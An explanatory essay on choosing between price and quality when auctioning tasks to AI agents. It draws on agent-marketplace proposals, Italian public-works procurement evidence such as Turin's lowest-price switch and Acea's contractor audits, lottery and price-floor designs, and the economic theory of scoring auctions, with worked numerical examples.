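# Price versus quality in auctions that allocate tasks among autonomous AI agents

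## Why the cheapest bid can be the wrong choice

In a task auction, a buyer announces a job, suppliers send offers, and the buyer awards the job to one of them. Governments buy roads and office supplies this way. More recently, researchers and companies have proposed or built auctions in which the suppliers, and sometimes the buyers, are AI agents. These are programs, usually running on a large language model, that carry out work such as fixing software or compiling a report with little supervision.

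The simplest way to pick the winner of such an auction is the lowest-price rule, which gives the task to the cheapest bidder, sometimes after a minimum quality check. This works well when every bidder would deliver the same thing. But AI agents differ in how often they succeed, and a failed attempt usually costs money too.

### From announcement to payment

Programs bid for work long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers that share out the parts of a problem by a procedure modelled on contracting. A computer with a task to hand out acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Idle machines rank the announcements and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task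 to the winner, which does the work and reports the result. If the winner breaks down, the manager can announce the task again.

Smith's protocol involves no payments. In his example, a network that maps vehicle traffic, a bid lists a machine's position and sensors, and the manager picks a group of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensor types. The programmer has to define what counts as a satisfactory bid for each task. In an earlier system, machines bid only their spare memory, which Smith considered just one of many ways to compare them. Because Smith's machines were working toward a common solution, the protocol needed no defence against exaggerated bids.

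Recent proposals add prices, which introduce conflicting interests. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) borrows its design from the automated auctions that sell advertising space while a web page loads. An exchange broadcasts a user's requirements, collects bids from groups of agents, picks a winner based on price, quality, time and risk, and settles the payment. Its example is a business trip to Beijing on a budget of $3,000. The winning group offers the trip for $2,150 with a 90% success rate; one rival asks $2,800 at 85% and another $5,500 at 95%. The choice is easy because the winner is both cheaper and more reliable than the only rival within budget.

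The simulation by Yang and colleagues was also an easy test. It compared five methods of allocating tasks, including random choice, in 1,350 trials, and average quality was between 0.929 and 0.939 for all five. The simulation assumed that all ten agents reported honestly, and their success rates ranged from 95% to almost 100%, so hardly any method could have picked a bad agent.

In *COALESCE* (2025), by Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, the buyer is an agent that decides whether to do work itself or outsource it. It splits up its task, identifies the parts that would be expensive to do alone and compares the costs of each option. If it outsources a part, it chooses a contractor and pays only after verifying the result. To estimate the full cost of outsourcing, the buyer adds to the contractor's price the costs of transferring data, checking the result, fitting it into the larger task and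 waiting for it. It also adds a risk cost, equal to the value of the task multiplied by the probability that something goes wrong. For a valuable task, an unreliable contractor with a low price can therefore cost more overall than a reliable one with a higher price.

The evidence for COALESCE is weak. Bhatt and colleagues report a 20.3% cost saving over 240 tasks, but they list only 28 confirmed calls to the models they used, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded. They also put the cost of doing a task locally at $0.00002 and the cost of hiring a contractor at $0.80 or more, so it is hard to see how outsourcing saved anything. Every task counted as a success, so the results can't inform the choice between a cheap agent and a good one.

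Other designs leave the choice to the buyer's judgement. In *Diagon* (2026), a testbed for markets of language-model agents, the agent that posts a job reads sealed bids and weighs price, reputation and proposed approach without a fixed formula. After delivery, it decides how much to pay, from half the winning bid to all of it.

### What operating marketplaces publish

The fullest public description of a working market is NEAR Agent Market's *Agent Market Skill*, the documentation for a site where agents hire one another and pay in cryptocurrency or dollars. A bid there consists of a price, a delivery time and a written proposal. The requester can choose any bidder, and the site holds the money in escrow until the requester accepts the work or someone settles a dispute. The documentation gives no formula for ranking bids and no rule for how the site automatically matches workers to "instant"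 jobs.

Requesters on NEAR Agent Market sometimes pass over the cheapest bid. On one job, a video script, three bidders with equal star ratings asked for 1, 1.57 and 2.8 NEAR (the site's main currency), and the bid of 1.57 won. The two cheapest bidders promised the same delivery time, so the most likely explanation is the written proposals, which only the requester can read. On another job, a bid of 14 NEAR with delivery in three days beat an equally rated bidder's offer of 12 NEAR with delivery in six, perhaps because it was faster. Two jobs are too few to show how requesters choose across the whole market.

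Morpheus, a network that sells access to AI models rather than finished tasks, comes closer to publishing a rule. The *rating* package (2024) in its open software, documented on pkg.go.dev, scores and sorts providers' bids. Price is one of the inputs, and the operator sets weights for speed, duration, past success and the provider's deposit. The documentation gives neither the values of the weights nor the exact formula. Circle's *Agent Marketplace* needs no rule for ranking bids because it is a catalogue of more than 600 services with posted prices, which agents filter by price and other fields. None of the three publishes a complete rule for choosing the winner of a task auction.

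A scoring rule is a published formula that combines price and quality into one number, and the job goes to the bid with the best score. In *3.2 Scoring Formula v1.0.0*, one developer's design for a network of agent workflows, success makes up 50% of the score, cost 25%, speed 15% and reliability 10%. The price weight of a scoring rule is how strongly it rewards a lower price relative to higher quality. Economists have a formal theory of auctions with such rules, but arithmetic is enough to explain the basic trade-off.

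### What the buyer cannot see

Buyers often cannot write quality into a contract because they cannot observe it. Economists distinguish two problems that result. Adverse selection occurs when an auction rule attracts or selects worse suppliers because the buyer cannot see their quality before the award. Moral hazard occurs when a supplier cuts effort or quality after winning because the buyer cannot observe what the supplier does.

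In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) present a small model in which the value of a job depends on the agent's ability, its effort and luck. The client sees neither ability nor effort, so the payment can depend only on the result. As an example of moral hazard, they cite the many AI companies that charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and so earn more when their agents give needlessly long answers.

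The lowest-price rule can lead to adverse selection. Suppose good agents cost more to run because they use a larger model or check their work more often. A buyer who compares only prices will keep choosing the cheaper agents, and the owners of the good agents will have little reason to keep bidding.

The usual remedy is to check a bidder's track record, such as success rates, ratings or test results from past jobs. Zhang and colleagues treat reputation as whatever a client can infer about an agent's ability from that history. But the history has to match the job. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for a decentralised rating system, gives a hypothetical example. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. A newer one has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent even for a security audit,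 although it has no record of doing one. Thirty audits is also a small sample, and sampling error makes an observed rate of 85% compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%.

### Agents A and B

Suppose now that the buyer knows each bidder's success rate. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time and costs 40 per attempt. Agent B succeeds 50% of the time and costs 15. Each bids its cost, and the buyer pays whether or not the attempt succeeds.

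The expected surplus from hiring an agent is its chance of success times the value of the job, minus its cost. Suppose agent A has a 0.9 chance of success and costs 40, while agent B has a 0.5 chance and costs 15. For a job worth 100, A yields 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 and B yields 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35, so the cheapest bid is the wrong choice. For a job worth 50, A yields 5 and B yields 10, so B is the better choice.

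Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) state in *MarketBench* that the more expensive agent is the better choice when the job's value, multiplied by the difference in success rates, exceeds the difference in costs. In this example, the success rates differ by 0.4 and the costs by 25, so A is the better choice when the job is worth more than 25 / 0.4 = 62.5. COALESCE's risk charge also favors A on a job worth 100. Counting only the risk of failure, A costs 40 plus a charge of 10, for a total of 50, and B costs 15 plus a charge of 50, for a total of 65. The difference of 15 equals the difference between the two agents' surpluses.

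No single price weight therefore suits every job. One extra percentage point of success is worth 1 on a job worth 100 but only 0.5 on a job worth 50, so price should count for less as the job's value rises. Using fixed weights means making an implicit assumption about that value. The scoring formula above gives success twice the weight of cost, measured as a share of the maximum budget, so one more point of success offsets extra spending of 2% of the budget. This is correct only if the job is worth twice its maximum budget.

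### When the buyer can try again

The comparison changes if the buyer can check the result for free and order another attempt after a failure. If attempts are independent, B needs two on average, so a success from B costs an average of 15 / 0.5 = 30. A success from A costs an average of 40 / 0.9, or about 44. B is now the better choice for any job worth doing, including the one worth 100, because the buyer eventually gets a success from either agent and only the cost differs.

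However, B needs several attempts to overtake A. The table shows the expected surplus on a job worth 100 when the buyer stops at the first success.

| Attempts allowed | A only | B only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 35 |
| 2 | 55 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 55.5 | 61.25 |
| No limit | 55.6 | 70 |

If there is time for only two attempts, hiring B first and A only if B fails beats both columns. That plan succeeds 95% of the time at an average cost of 35, for a surplus of 60. Buying simultaneous attempts from B saves time but works less well, because the buyer pays for all of them. Two at once yield a surplus of 45 and three yield 42.5, both less than a single attempt by A.

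An agent paid only for success must charge enough to cover its failed attempts. Fradkin and Krishnan derive the break-even bid as cost divided by the chance of success, so B would ask for 30 and A for about 44. The agent with the lower of these bids is the better choice when retries are unlimited. If the buyer gets only one attempt at the job worth 100, A is still the better choice, with an expected net value of 50 compared with 35 for B. Whether agents would report their chances of success truthfully under such payments is a separate problem.

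B's advantage depends entirely on its attempts being independent, and software often fails the same way twice. In the extreme case, B can always do half of all jobs and can never do the other half. Its success rate is still 50%, but a retry achieves nothing and costs another 15. A single attempt by A is then again better than anything B can offer alone. Switching agents after a failure is still worthwhile. If A can do everything B can and more, trying B first and then A yields 55.

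Fradkin and Krishnan's data suggest that failures overlap. In April 2026 they published results for six models, all since superseded: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5-mini. On 50 software-repair tasks, the best single model solved 37, and picking the best model for each task would have solved 42, so all six failed on the other eight. If the models' failures had been independent, all six would have failed on fewer than one task in fifty, even if each failed half the time. Failures probably overlap even more between repeated attempts by one model than between attempts by different models.

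Delay, checking and harm also count against B, because it makes more attempts and fails more often. If each failure does damage worth *h*, such as a deleted file or a wrong payment to a customer, a success from B costs 30 + *h* and a success from A costs about 44.4 + 0.11*h*, so A is the better choice when *h* is above 16.25. The same threshold applies to a charge on every attempt, whether for a day's delay or for an expert's time in checking the result. The charges add up, so 6 each for delay, checking and harm are together enough to favour A. A hard deadline can also favour A by ruling out the third attempt.

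Undetected failures are even worse. If faulty code passes the buyer's tests, the buyer has no reason to order another attempt, so the comparison between bids has to assume a single attempt and include the damage the faulty code causes.

The buyer in this example also knows that the success rates are 90% and 50%. A real buyer has to estimate them, and asking the agents is a poor method so far. Fradkin and Krishnan had their six models forecast their own chances of success on 93 software-repair tasks. The forecasts averaged 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 63.2% for GPT-5.2, but both models solved 80.6% of the tasks.

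## Italian public works: lowest-price awards and the use of past performance

Governments were buying work of unknown quality long before anyone hired AI agents. A new road, for example, may start to crack two years after the government has paid the contractor. Italian authorities have tried several ways of awarding public works contracts, and economists have measured what happened to prices and performance.

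### When an auction does worse than a fixed offer

Price competition helps a buyer if the cheapest supplier is the most efficient one. Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, studied markets in which only the suppliers know their quality. If the suppliers with lower costs also do lower-quality work, a buyer who holds an auction tends to get the worst work on offer. Extra bidders aggravate the problem, because the cheapest of ten suppliers is likely to be cheaper, and so worse, than the cheapest of two.

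Manelli and Vincent's alternative is to put the suppliers in some order and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts. The buyer usually pays more than in an auction but no longer selects for low quality. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, restates their conditions for suppliers who all look alike to the buyer. Let *q* be a supplier's cost, which also measures its quality, and let *v*(*q*) be the value of its work to the buyer. The choice of method depends on a quantity called the virtual surplus:

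*v*(*q*) − *q* − *F*(*q*)/*f*(*q*)

Here *F*(*q*) is the share of suppliers with costs below *q*, and *f*(*q*) is the density of suppliers at *q*. The first two terms give the surplus from hiring a supplier with cost *q*. The last term reflects the profit that goes to cheaper suppliers, because a buyer willing to pay *q* cannot stop them asking for *q* too.

If the virtual surplus falls steadily as cost rises, the buyer does best with an auction that has a maximum price. If it rises steadily, the buyer does best by offering a price that even the most expensive supplier would accept. The first supplier approached then takes the job, so the choice of supplier is in effect random.

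To illustrate the difference, suppose two agents like A and B bid for a task. Each agent's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 40, and success rates rise linearly with cost from 50% to 90%. The buyer knows this pattern but cannot tell how good either agent is. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, so each agent does best by bidding its true cost. The table compares the buyer's expected net value from this auction with the expected net value from offering 40 to one agent chosen at random.

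| Value of the job | Second-price auction | Fixed offer of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.7 | 30 |
| 125 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 200 | 95 | 100 |

The auction is better than the fixed offer for jobs worth less than 125. This threshold is twice the value at which a buyer who could see quality would prefer agent A to agent B. It is higher because the fixed offer overpays every agent that would have worked for less.

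All of this assumes that cheap suppliers do worse work. If an agent is cheap because its owner runs it more efficiently, the lowest-price rule selects the right agent.

### Turin's switch to the lowest price

In 2003 Turin moved from an award rule that worked much like a lottery to a lowest-price rule. Contractors for Italian public works bid a discount on a reserve price, the most the authority will pay. For contracts below about €5 million, national rules had required an "average-bid" auction, which excluded the largest discounts as unreliable. The authority set aside the top and bottom tenth of discounts and averaged the rest. It then averaged the discounts between this mean and the top tenth, and the highest discount below that second average won. Bidders therefore based their discounts on what they expected others to bid, and winning discounts in Turin settled at around 18%.

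The rule also encouraged collusion. After a case against about 95 firms accused of forming eight cartels, the Municipality of Turin adopted the lowest-price rule in January 2003, and the County of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged both reforms in court, which kept other authorities from copying them until 2006.

In *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, Decarolis (2013) used that delay to compare changes in Turin with changes over the same years at other northern Italian authorities that still used average-bid auctions. He matched them on population, number of auctions held, or both, because these traits predicted which authorities switched voluntarily once they could. The contracts were simple, mostly for roadworks, with reserve prices between €300,000 and €5 million.

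| Effect of the switch | Municipality of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, in points of the reserve price | +12 to 14 | about +8 |
| Cost overrun, in points of the reserve price | +4 to 7 | about a third as large, not statistically significant |
| Delay, as a share of the contract period | +19% to 39% | about a third as large, not statistically significant |
| Days from opening the bids to the award | +24 to 34 | +35 to 59 |

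By these estimates, the Municipality lost between a third and a half of its initial savings when contractors renegotiated. The abstract of the journal version, Decarolis (2014), reports a loss of half or more. The final cost still fell by about 8% of the reserve price, or €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. Decarolis estimates the extra wages for checking bids at no more than about €19,000.

The lowest-price rule therefore saved the Municipality money compared with a method that chose winners almost at random. This saving does not account for delays to road users or the quality of the finished work, which Decarolis could not observe. Part of it may also have come from breaking up the cartels.

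The County saved less at the auction but had less trouble with overruns and delays, perhaps because it spent longer screening bids. Engineers ask a low bidder to justify its price and can reject an offer that seems too low to be credible. Authorities rejected the lowest bid in about 10% of lowest-price auctions. Another possible reason is that the County relied more on state transfers and was less able to pay for overruns, which may have made it stricter with contractors. The evidence on performance is weaker than the evidence on price. When Decarolis allowed each authority its own time trend, the effects on overruns and delays were no longer statistically significant, while the effect on discounts remained.

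Small authorities found it hardest to screen bids. From November 2008, Italy banned average-bid auctions for contracts above €1 million. Among authorities that had to switch to lowest-price awards, the average winning discount rose from about 16% to 36%, but the time needed to award a contract rose about twice as much as it did among authorities that had switched by choice. Small authorities complained that they lacked the staff to check bids, and in May 2011 Italy brought back average-bid auctions.

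### Price floors and lotteries

Screening relies on an official's judgement of each suspicious bid, whereas a price floor excludes very low bids automatically. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) proposes a "lowball lottery auction", which has a floor price and a reserve price. In Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You’re Concerned about Quality* (2024), Persico explains that the buyer gradually lowers the price and bidders drop out. If several bidders remain when the price reaches the floor, the buyer draws lots among them.

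In the written-bid version described by Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025) in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?*, each supplier bids its cost or the floor, whichever is higher, and the winner receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose the floor is 25 and the reserve price is 40. If three agents have costs of 18, 22 and 33, the first two both bid 25, and a draw between them picks the winner, who receives 25. If the costs are 22, 30 and 36, the first agent bids 25, wins without a draw and receives 30.

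The buyer would rather hire whichever of the two agents that bid the floor has higher costs, since it probably does better work. But if the rule favoured higher bids, low-cost agents would bid high too. The most the buyer can do is give every agent in that range the same chance of being hired.

A floor is the right remedy when the virtual surplus first rises with cost and then falls, which happens when a small increase in cost greatly improves the work of low-cost suppliers but not high-cost ones. In one of Zhang's examples, two suppliers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer values the work of a supplier with cost *q* at 4*q* − 2*q*². An ordinary second-price auction and a random choice both give the buyer an expected payoff of 0.333. The best floor, 0.75, raises it to 0.368, about 10% more.

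A floor on bids does not help when quality rises fastest among the most expensive suppliers. Zhang gives the example of a machine whose expected life rises steeply at the high end of cost. The best rule accepts only bids up to 0.346 or of exactly 1. Low-cost suppliers still compete on price, while all the others bid 1 and have an equal chance of winning. The buyer's payoff is 0.448, compared with 0.413 in an ordinary auction and 0.394 with a random choice. A buyer therefore has to know how quality varies with cost before deciding which bids to ban.

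Lopomo and colleagues estimated what Italian authorities would have gained by using their auction, the lowball lottery, for contracts that had gone to the lowest bidder. They measured quality by delays and cost overruns. Award prices would have been higher, but fewer overruns and delays would have more than offset the increase, leaving a net saving that Kellogg Insight puts at "a few percentage points". This is a simulation based on past bids, so it does not show how contractors would behave in a real lowball lottery.

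Bidders are likely to respond to a lottery by entering it several times under different names. When Bangladesh awarded small contracts by lottery, larger bidders created several firms to improve their odds, as Estache and colleagues report from a World Bank evaluation. In an online market for AI agents, it would be even easier for one party to secretly run several seller accounts. A lottery also tends to leave suppliers with more profit than an ordinary auction, at the buyer's expense.

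### Acea's audits

Under a price floor, a contractor with an excellent record has no advantage over one with a terrible record. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies Acea, a buyer that decided to reward good records. Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. In 2007, after several deadly accidents, it changed how it inspected contractors working on its electricity grid.

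Acea's engineers began to visit sites with a fixed list of 136 items, covering safety, materials, machinery and the legal status of workers, and marked each as pass, fail or impossible to inspect. A typical visit covered 34 items. The audits began in October 2007, but Acea told contractors only in December that it planned to use the results to award future contracts. It would compute a reputation score for each contractor, the weighted share of items passed over the previous 12 months, and rank bids by this formula:

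0.75 × (1 − price/reserve price) + 0.25 × reputation score

Ten more points of compliance could offset a price increase of 3.3% of the reserve price. A contractor with fewer than seven audits in the past year would receive the other bidders' average score, so that newcomers were not shut out.

Overall compliance was about 25% before the announcement. It rose to more than 80% before Acea held the first auction under the new rule, and later settled at around 90%. The table gives the percentage of items passed in four of the largest categories.

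| Category | Before the announcement | Between announcement and first scoring auction | While Acea used the formula | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 31 | 75 | 92 | 96 |
| Site regularity | 10 | 61 | 84 | 94 |
| Execution of works | 19 | 84 | 97 | 98 |
| Documentation | 33 | 65 | 84 | 93 |

Contractors improved most on the items with the highest weights, which suggests that they were responding to the formula. This can lead contractors to neglect whatever the auditors do not check, but blackouts, which were not part of the score, also became rarer and shorter than at other Italian utilities. Acea had not introduced the audits in its water network, which showed no similar improvement.

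Most of the gain came from existing contractors doing better work, and all groups improved, from frequent winners to occasional ones. About half of the earlier bidders eventually stopped bidding, but they left gradually and with no clear link to the announcement. The audits therefore seem to have reduced moral hazard more than adverse selection. The owner of an AI agent could similarly improve its work by paying for more checks or a larger model.

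Acea did not clearly pay more for better work. Compared with other utilities, its winning discounts rose by 6 to 7 points of the reserve price after the announcement. Andreyanov and colleagues attribute this to contractors competing for jobs on which auditors could score them. Discounts returned to roughly their old level once most contractors had good scores, then rose again by 3 to 5 points when Acea started using the formula.

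Because the formula also changed how firms bid, the researchers estimated a model from 34 scoring auctions held in early 2011. It predicts an average discount of 27.0% under a price-only rule and 26.8% under Acea's formula, a difference that is not statistically significant. The winners' costs were slightly higher under the formula, but their profits were about 12% lower. A high-cost contractor with a good record could compete with a low-cost one with a poor record, so both had to bid closer to cost. In the model, this can happen only if contractors differ in quality as well as in cost. If they differ only in cost, the buyer pays for the better work through higher prices.

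Andreyanov and colleagues value the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million a year and the improvement in safety at €3.5 million to €5.3 million. The safety figure is rough because it uses an engineers' rule of thumb to convert minor lapses into deaths. Under the researchers' most pessimistic assumption about prices, the reform cost Acea €2.2 million a year, well below the benefits.

These results do not show that 75% was the right price weight. Most of the improvement came before Acea had awarded any contracts using the formula, and compliance stayed high after it returned to price-only auctions in 2011. Acea kept the audits and could now suspend work if they revealed serious problems. The audits and the prospect of consequences may have mattered more than the exact weight. Their effect may also have been larger than it would be elsewhere, because Italy's slow courts had made the penalties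 in Acea's contracts unenforceable.

Rewarding past performance also costs contractors money, because they pay for a good record before they bid and do not get the money back if they lose. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) shows that under the best rule that treats all firms alike, each firm invests less in quality as the number of bidders grows, because it wins less often. A buyer sometimes does better by openly favouring one firm, because fewer rivals then spend money on records without winning.

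### The case for the lowest price

Favouritism is usually a reason to avoid scoring quality. Any losing bidder can check which price was lowest, but a quality score depends on the people who award the points and set the weights. Estache and colleagues note that a firm may try to influence those weights. *When can lotteries improve public procurement processes*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, says that clear selection criteria leave less room for corruption. Research from Ecuador, summarised by Estache and colleagues, supports this. It found that political connections helped firms much less in auctions than in contracts awarded at officials' discretion, and not at all in contracts awarded by lottery.

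Acea tried to limit favouritism by choosing sites at random each week and drawing three-person audit teams at random from about 12 engineers. Contractors still complained, and Acea's own staff disagreed over whether Italian and European law allowed a formula that scored the bidder rather than the bid. Acea dropped the formula after about a year. The contractors' complaints are not good evidence that the scores were unfair, because the formula had also cut their profits.

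A lowest-price rule is also simpler for everyone involved. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Bidding on price and quality* (2023), Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues found that buyers did worse than theory predicted when sellers had to choose both a price and a quality, which the researchers attribute partly to the complexity of the decision. But the administrative savings from a lowest-price rule are smaller if officials have to screen the bids, as in Turin, where screening added weeks. Acea reported that its new audits cost no more than the written inspections they replaced.

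A lowest-price rule also leaves room for corruption after the award. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018) warn in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* that if nobody checks performance, taking discretion away from the officials who choose suppliers may only move corruption to contract enforcement. A supplier that expects to bribe an inspector into accepting poor work can afford to submit the lowest bid.

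## Scoring auctions: letting suppliers bid on price and quality together

Acea's formula rewarded contractors for what auditors had found on earlier jobs. Most of the economic theory of scoring auctions instead deals with contractible quality, meaning quality that a supplier can promise in its bid for the current job and that the buyer can check on delivery and enforce.

Completion time is a standard example. In "A+B bidding" for American highway work, a contractor bids a price (A) and a number of days (B), and the authority adds a charge per day for the time that road users lose. If the charge is $20,000 a day, an offer of $5 million and 100 days counts as $7 million. It beats an offer of $4.8 million and 120 days, which counts as $7.2 million. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that by 2003, 38 states used the method for large projects where time was critical.

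### Che's model

Yeon-Koo Che worked out the basic theory in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). A buyer values work of quality *q* at *V*(*q*) and pays a price *p*. A supplier's cost, *c*(*q*, *θ*), rises with quality and with *θ*, a measure of the supplier's inefficiency that only the supplier knows. The buyer announces a scoring rule, which for now is its net value, *V*(*q*) − *p*. Each supplier then submits a price and a quality, and the highest score wins.

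In a first-score auction, the winner delivers the quality it offered at the price it offered. In a second-score auction, the winner only has to match the score of the best losing offer, using any combination of price and quality.

Suppose a supplier has decided to offer a score of *s*. Its price must then be *V*(*q*) − *s*, so its profit from winning is:

*V*(*q*) − *c*(*q*, *θ*) − *s*

The target score only subtracts a constant from the supplier's profit, so whatever score the supplier aims for, its best quality is the one that maximises *V*(*q*) − *c*(*q*, *θ*). This quality also creates the most value for buyer and supplier together. Competition then affects only the price. The maximum of *V*(*q*) − *c*(*q*, *θ*) is the highest score the supplier can offer without making a loss.

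For example, let *V*(*q*) = 10*q* and *c*(*q*, *θ*) = *θq*²/2, and suppose two suppliers bid, with *θ* = 1 and *θ* = 2. If the first supplier raises its quality from 9 to 10, its cost rises by 9.5 and it can charge 10 more for the same score, so the increase is worthwhile. Going from 10 to 11 would add 10.5 to its cost and still only 10 to its price. In general the best quality is 10/*θ*, so the suppliers choose 10 and 5. Their costs are 50 and 25, and the highest scores they can offer without losing money are 100 − 50 = 50 and 50 − 25 = 25.

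In the second-score auction, each supplier does best by bidding the highest score it can offer without losing money, for the same reason that bidders in a second-price auction bid their true cost. The first supplier wins with a score of 50 but has to deliver a score of only 25, which it does by supplying quality 10 at a price of 75. It earns 25, and the buyer also gains 25.

To make a profit in a first-score auction, a supplier must offer a lower score than the highest it could offer without a loss. How much lower depends on what it believes about its rival. Suppose each supplier knows only that the other's *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. In equilibrium, each offers the highest score its rival could offer without a loss, averaged over rivals less efficient than itself. For the supplier with *θ* = 1, this is 50 × ln 2, or 34.7, so it offers quality 10 for 65.3. With this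 particular rival, the buyer does better than in the second-score auction, but it would do worse if the rival were stronger. Averaged over all possible pairs of suppliers, both formats give the buyer 30.7.

Suppliers may also learn their true costs only after winning, as an AI agent does when a software bug turns out to be harder than it looked. Asker and Cantillon point out that the buyer can then make the winning score binding rather than the exact offer. Suppose the winner in the second-score example discovers that its *θ* is really 2. Delivering quality 10 would now cost 100, so at a price of 75 it would lose 25. If it owes only a score of 25, it can deliver quality 5 for 25 and break even, and the buyer still gains 25. American highway authorities do something similar with bonuses for early completion and penalties for late completion.

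### Setting a minimum quality instead

A simpler approach is to set a minimum quality and take the lowest price. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a similar approach for language models. Providers compete in a second-price auction to answer a user's queries at a guaranteed quality level, and each bids its average cost.

Suppose the buyer in the example sets a minimum quality *f*. Neither supplier gains by exceeding it, so their costs are *f*²/2 and *f*². The first supplier wins a second-price auction and receives *f*², leaving the buyer with 10*f* − *f*². The buyer's gain is greatest at *f* = 5, where it equals the 25 from the second-score auction. At that standard, the first supplier delivers half the quality it would choose in a scoring auction, and its profit falls from 25 to 12.5.

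The buyer also has to know something about costs to find the best standard. If each supplier's *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, the best standard is *f* = 6, which gives the buyer 30 on average, compared with 30.7 from the scoring auction. A standard of 3 or 9 gives only 22.5. Asker and Cantillon prove that a scoring rule equal to the buyer's true preferences always does better on average than a minimum standard, but here its advantage over the best standard is about 2%. Small practical difficulties, such as the complexity that hurt buyers in the experiment by Camboni and colleagues, could cancel that advantage.

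### Why a buyer should under-reward quality

If the buyer scores quality at its full value, suppliers choose the quality that creates the most total value, but the winner keeps some of that value as profit. Che showed that a buyer can do better by publishing a rule that rewards quality less than the buyer values it.

The reason is that efficient suppliers have the biggest cost advantage at high quality. If a supplier with a given *θ* delivers quality *q*, every more efficient supplier could deliver the same quality for less, and the buyer has to leave those suppliers a profit that reflects the saving. With *θ* spread evenly between 1 and 2, this adds (*θ* − 1)*q*²/2 to what quality really costs the buyer. It plays the same role as the last term of the virtual surplus in the previous section. The full cost is therefore:

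*θq*²/2 + (*θ* − 1)*q*²/2 = (2*θ* − 1)*q*²/2

An extra unit of quality is worth 10 to the buyer and adds (2*θ* − 1)*q* to this cost. The best quality for the buyer is therefore 10/(2*θ* − 1) instead of 10/*θ*. The most efficient supplier still delivers 10, but a supplier with *θ* = 1.5 delivers 5 instead of 6.7, and one with *θ* = 2 delivers 3.3 instead of 5. The number of bidders does not affect these quality levels.

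The buyer can induce them by announcing the score 5*q* + *q*²/4 − *p*. Under this rule, an extra unit of quality earns 5 + *q*/2 points, which is less than its true value of 10 at every quality level below the top. The table compares the two rules in a second-score auction.

| Suppliers' *θ* | Full reward: quality, price, buyer's gain | Reduced reward: quality, price, buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
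| 1 and 1 | 10, 50, 50 | 10, 50, 50 |
| 1 and 2 | 10, 75, 25 | 10, 66.7, 33.3 |
| 2 and 2 | 5, 25, 25 | 3.3, 11.1, 22.2 |
| Average over all pairs | buyer's gain 30.7 | buyer's gain 32.4 |

The buyer gains when an efficient supplier faces a weak rival, because the reduced reward shrinks the efficient supplier's lead. The buyer loses when both suppliers are inefficient, because they deliver too little quality. A cruder rule that credits each unit of quality with 8 points instead of 10 gives the buyer an average of 32.0, which captures about three quarters of the possible improvement. Cutting the reward to 5 points gives an average of only 27.0, less than the buyer gets by rewarding quality in full.

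All of this depends on the buyer committing to the rule it announces. When both suppliers have *θ* = 2, the buyer and the winner would both gain by agreeing on a higher quality at a higher price after the auction. If suppliers expect the buyer to do that, they will not bid as the announced rule was designed to make them bid. Asker and Cantillon note that the law usually binds a public authority to its call for tenders. A private buyer could sign a contract with bidders before the auction and let an outside auditor enforce it, or rely on its reputation if it buys often. A buyer that cannot commit should announce its true preferences.

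### Suppliers that differ in several ways

In Che's model, one number describes a supplier, but real suppliers may have low fixed costs and find it expensive to raise quality, or the reverse. For example, an AI agent running on a small model might do a basic job cheaply but need many extra checks to do a very good one.

Asker and Cantillon show that the buyer can still rank such suppliers by one number, the pseudotype, which is the highest score a supplier can offer without a loss. The 50 and 25 in the example are pseudotypes. Suppose one supplier has *θ* = 2 and no fixed cost, while another has *θ* = 1.25 and a fixed cost of 15. The first can break even with quality 5 at a price of 25, and the second with quality 8 at a price of 55. Both offers score 25, so the suppliers bid equally aggressively and have the same chance of winning, although the second would deliver higher quality at a higher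 price. A third supplier with *θ* = 1 and a fixed cost of 30 can improve quality at the lowest cost, but its pseudotype is only 20.

This reduction to a single number works only if the score falls one-for-one with price and one supplier's costs carry no information about another's. If suppliers' pseudotypes also follow the same distribution, first-score and second-score auctions still give the buyer the same result on average.

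The advice to under-reward quality holds less generally. In *Procurement when price and quality matter*, Asker and Cantillon (2010) study suppliers whose fixed cost and cost of adding quality are each either high or low. They find no systematic bias against quality in the buyer's best procedure. This procedure also depends on the number of bidders, and a scoring auction usually cannot reproduce it. One reason is that two suppliers with the same cost of adding quality always choose the same quality in a scoring auction, even when the buyer would prefer to treat them differently because their fixed costs differ.

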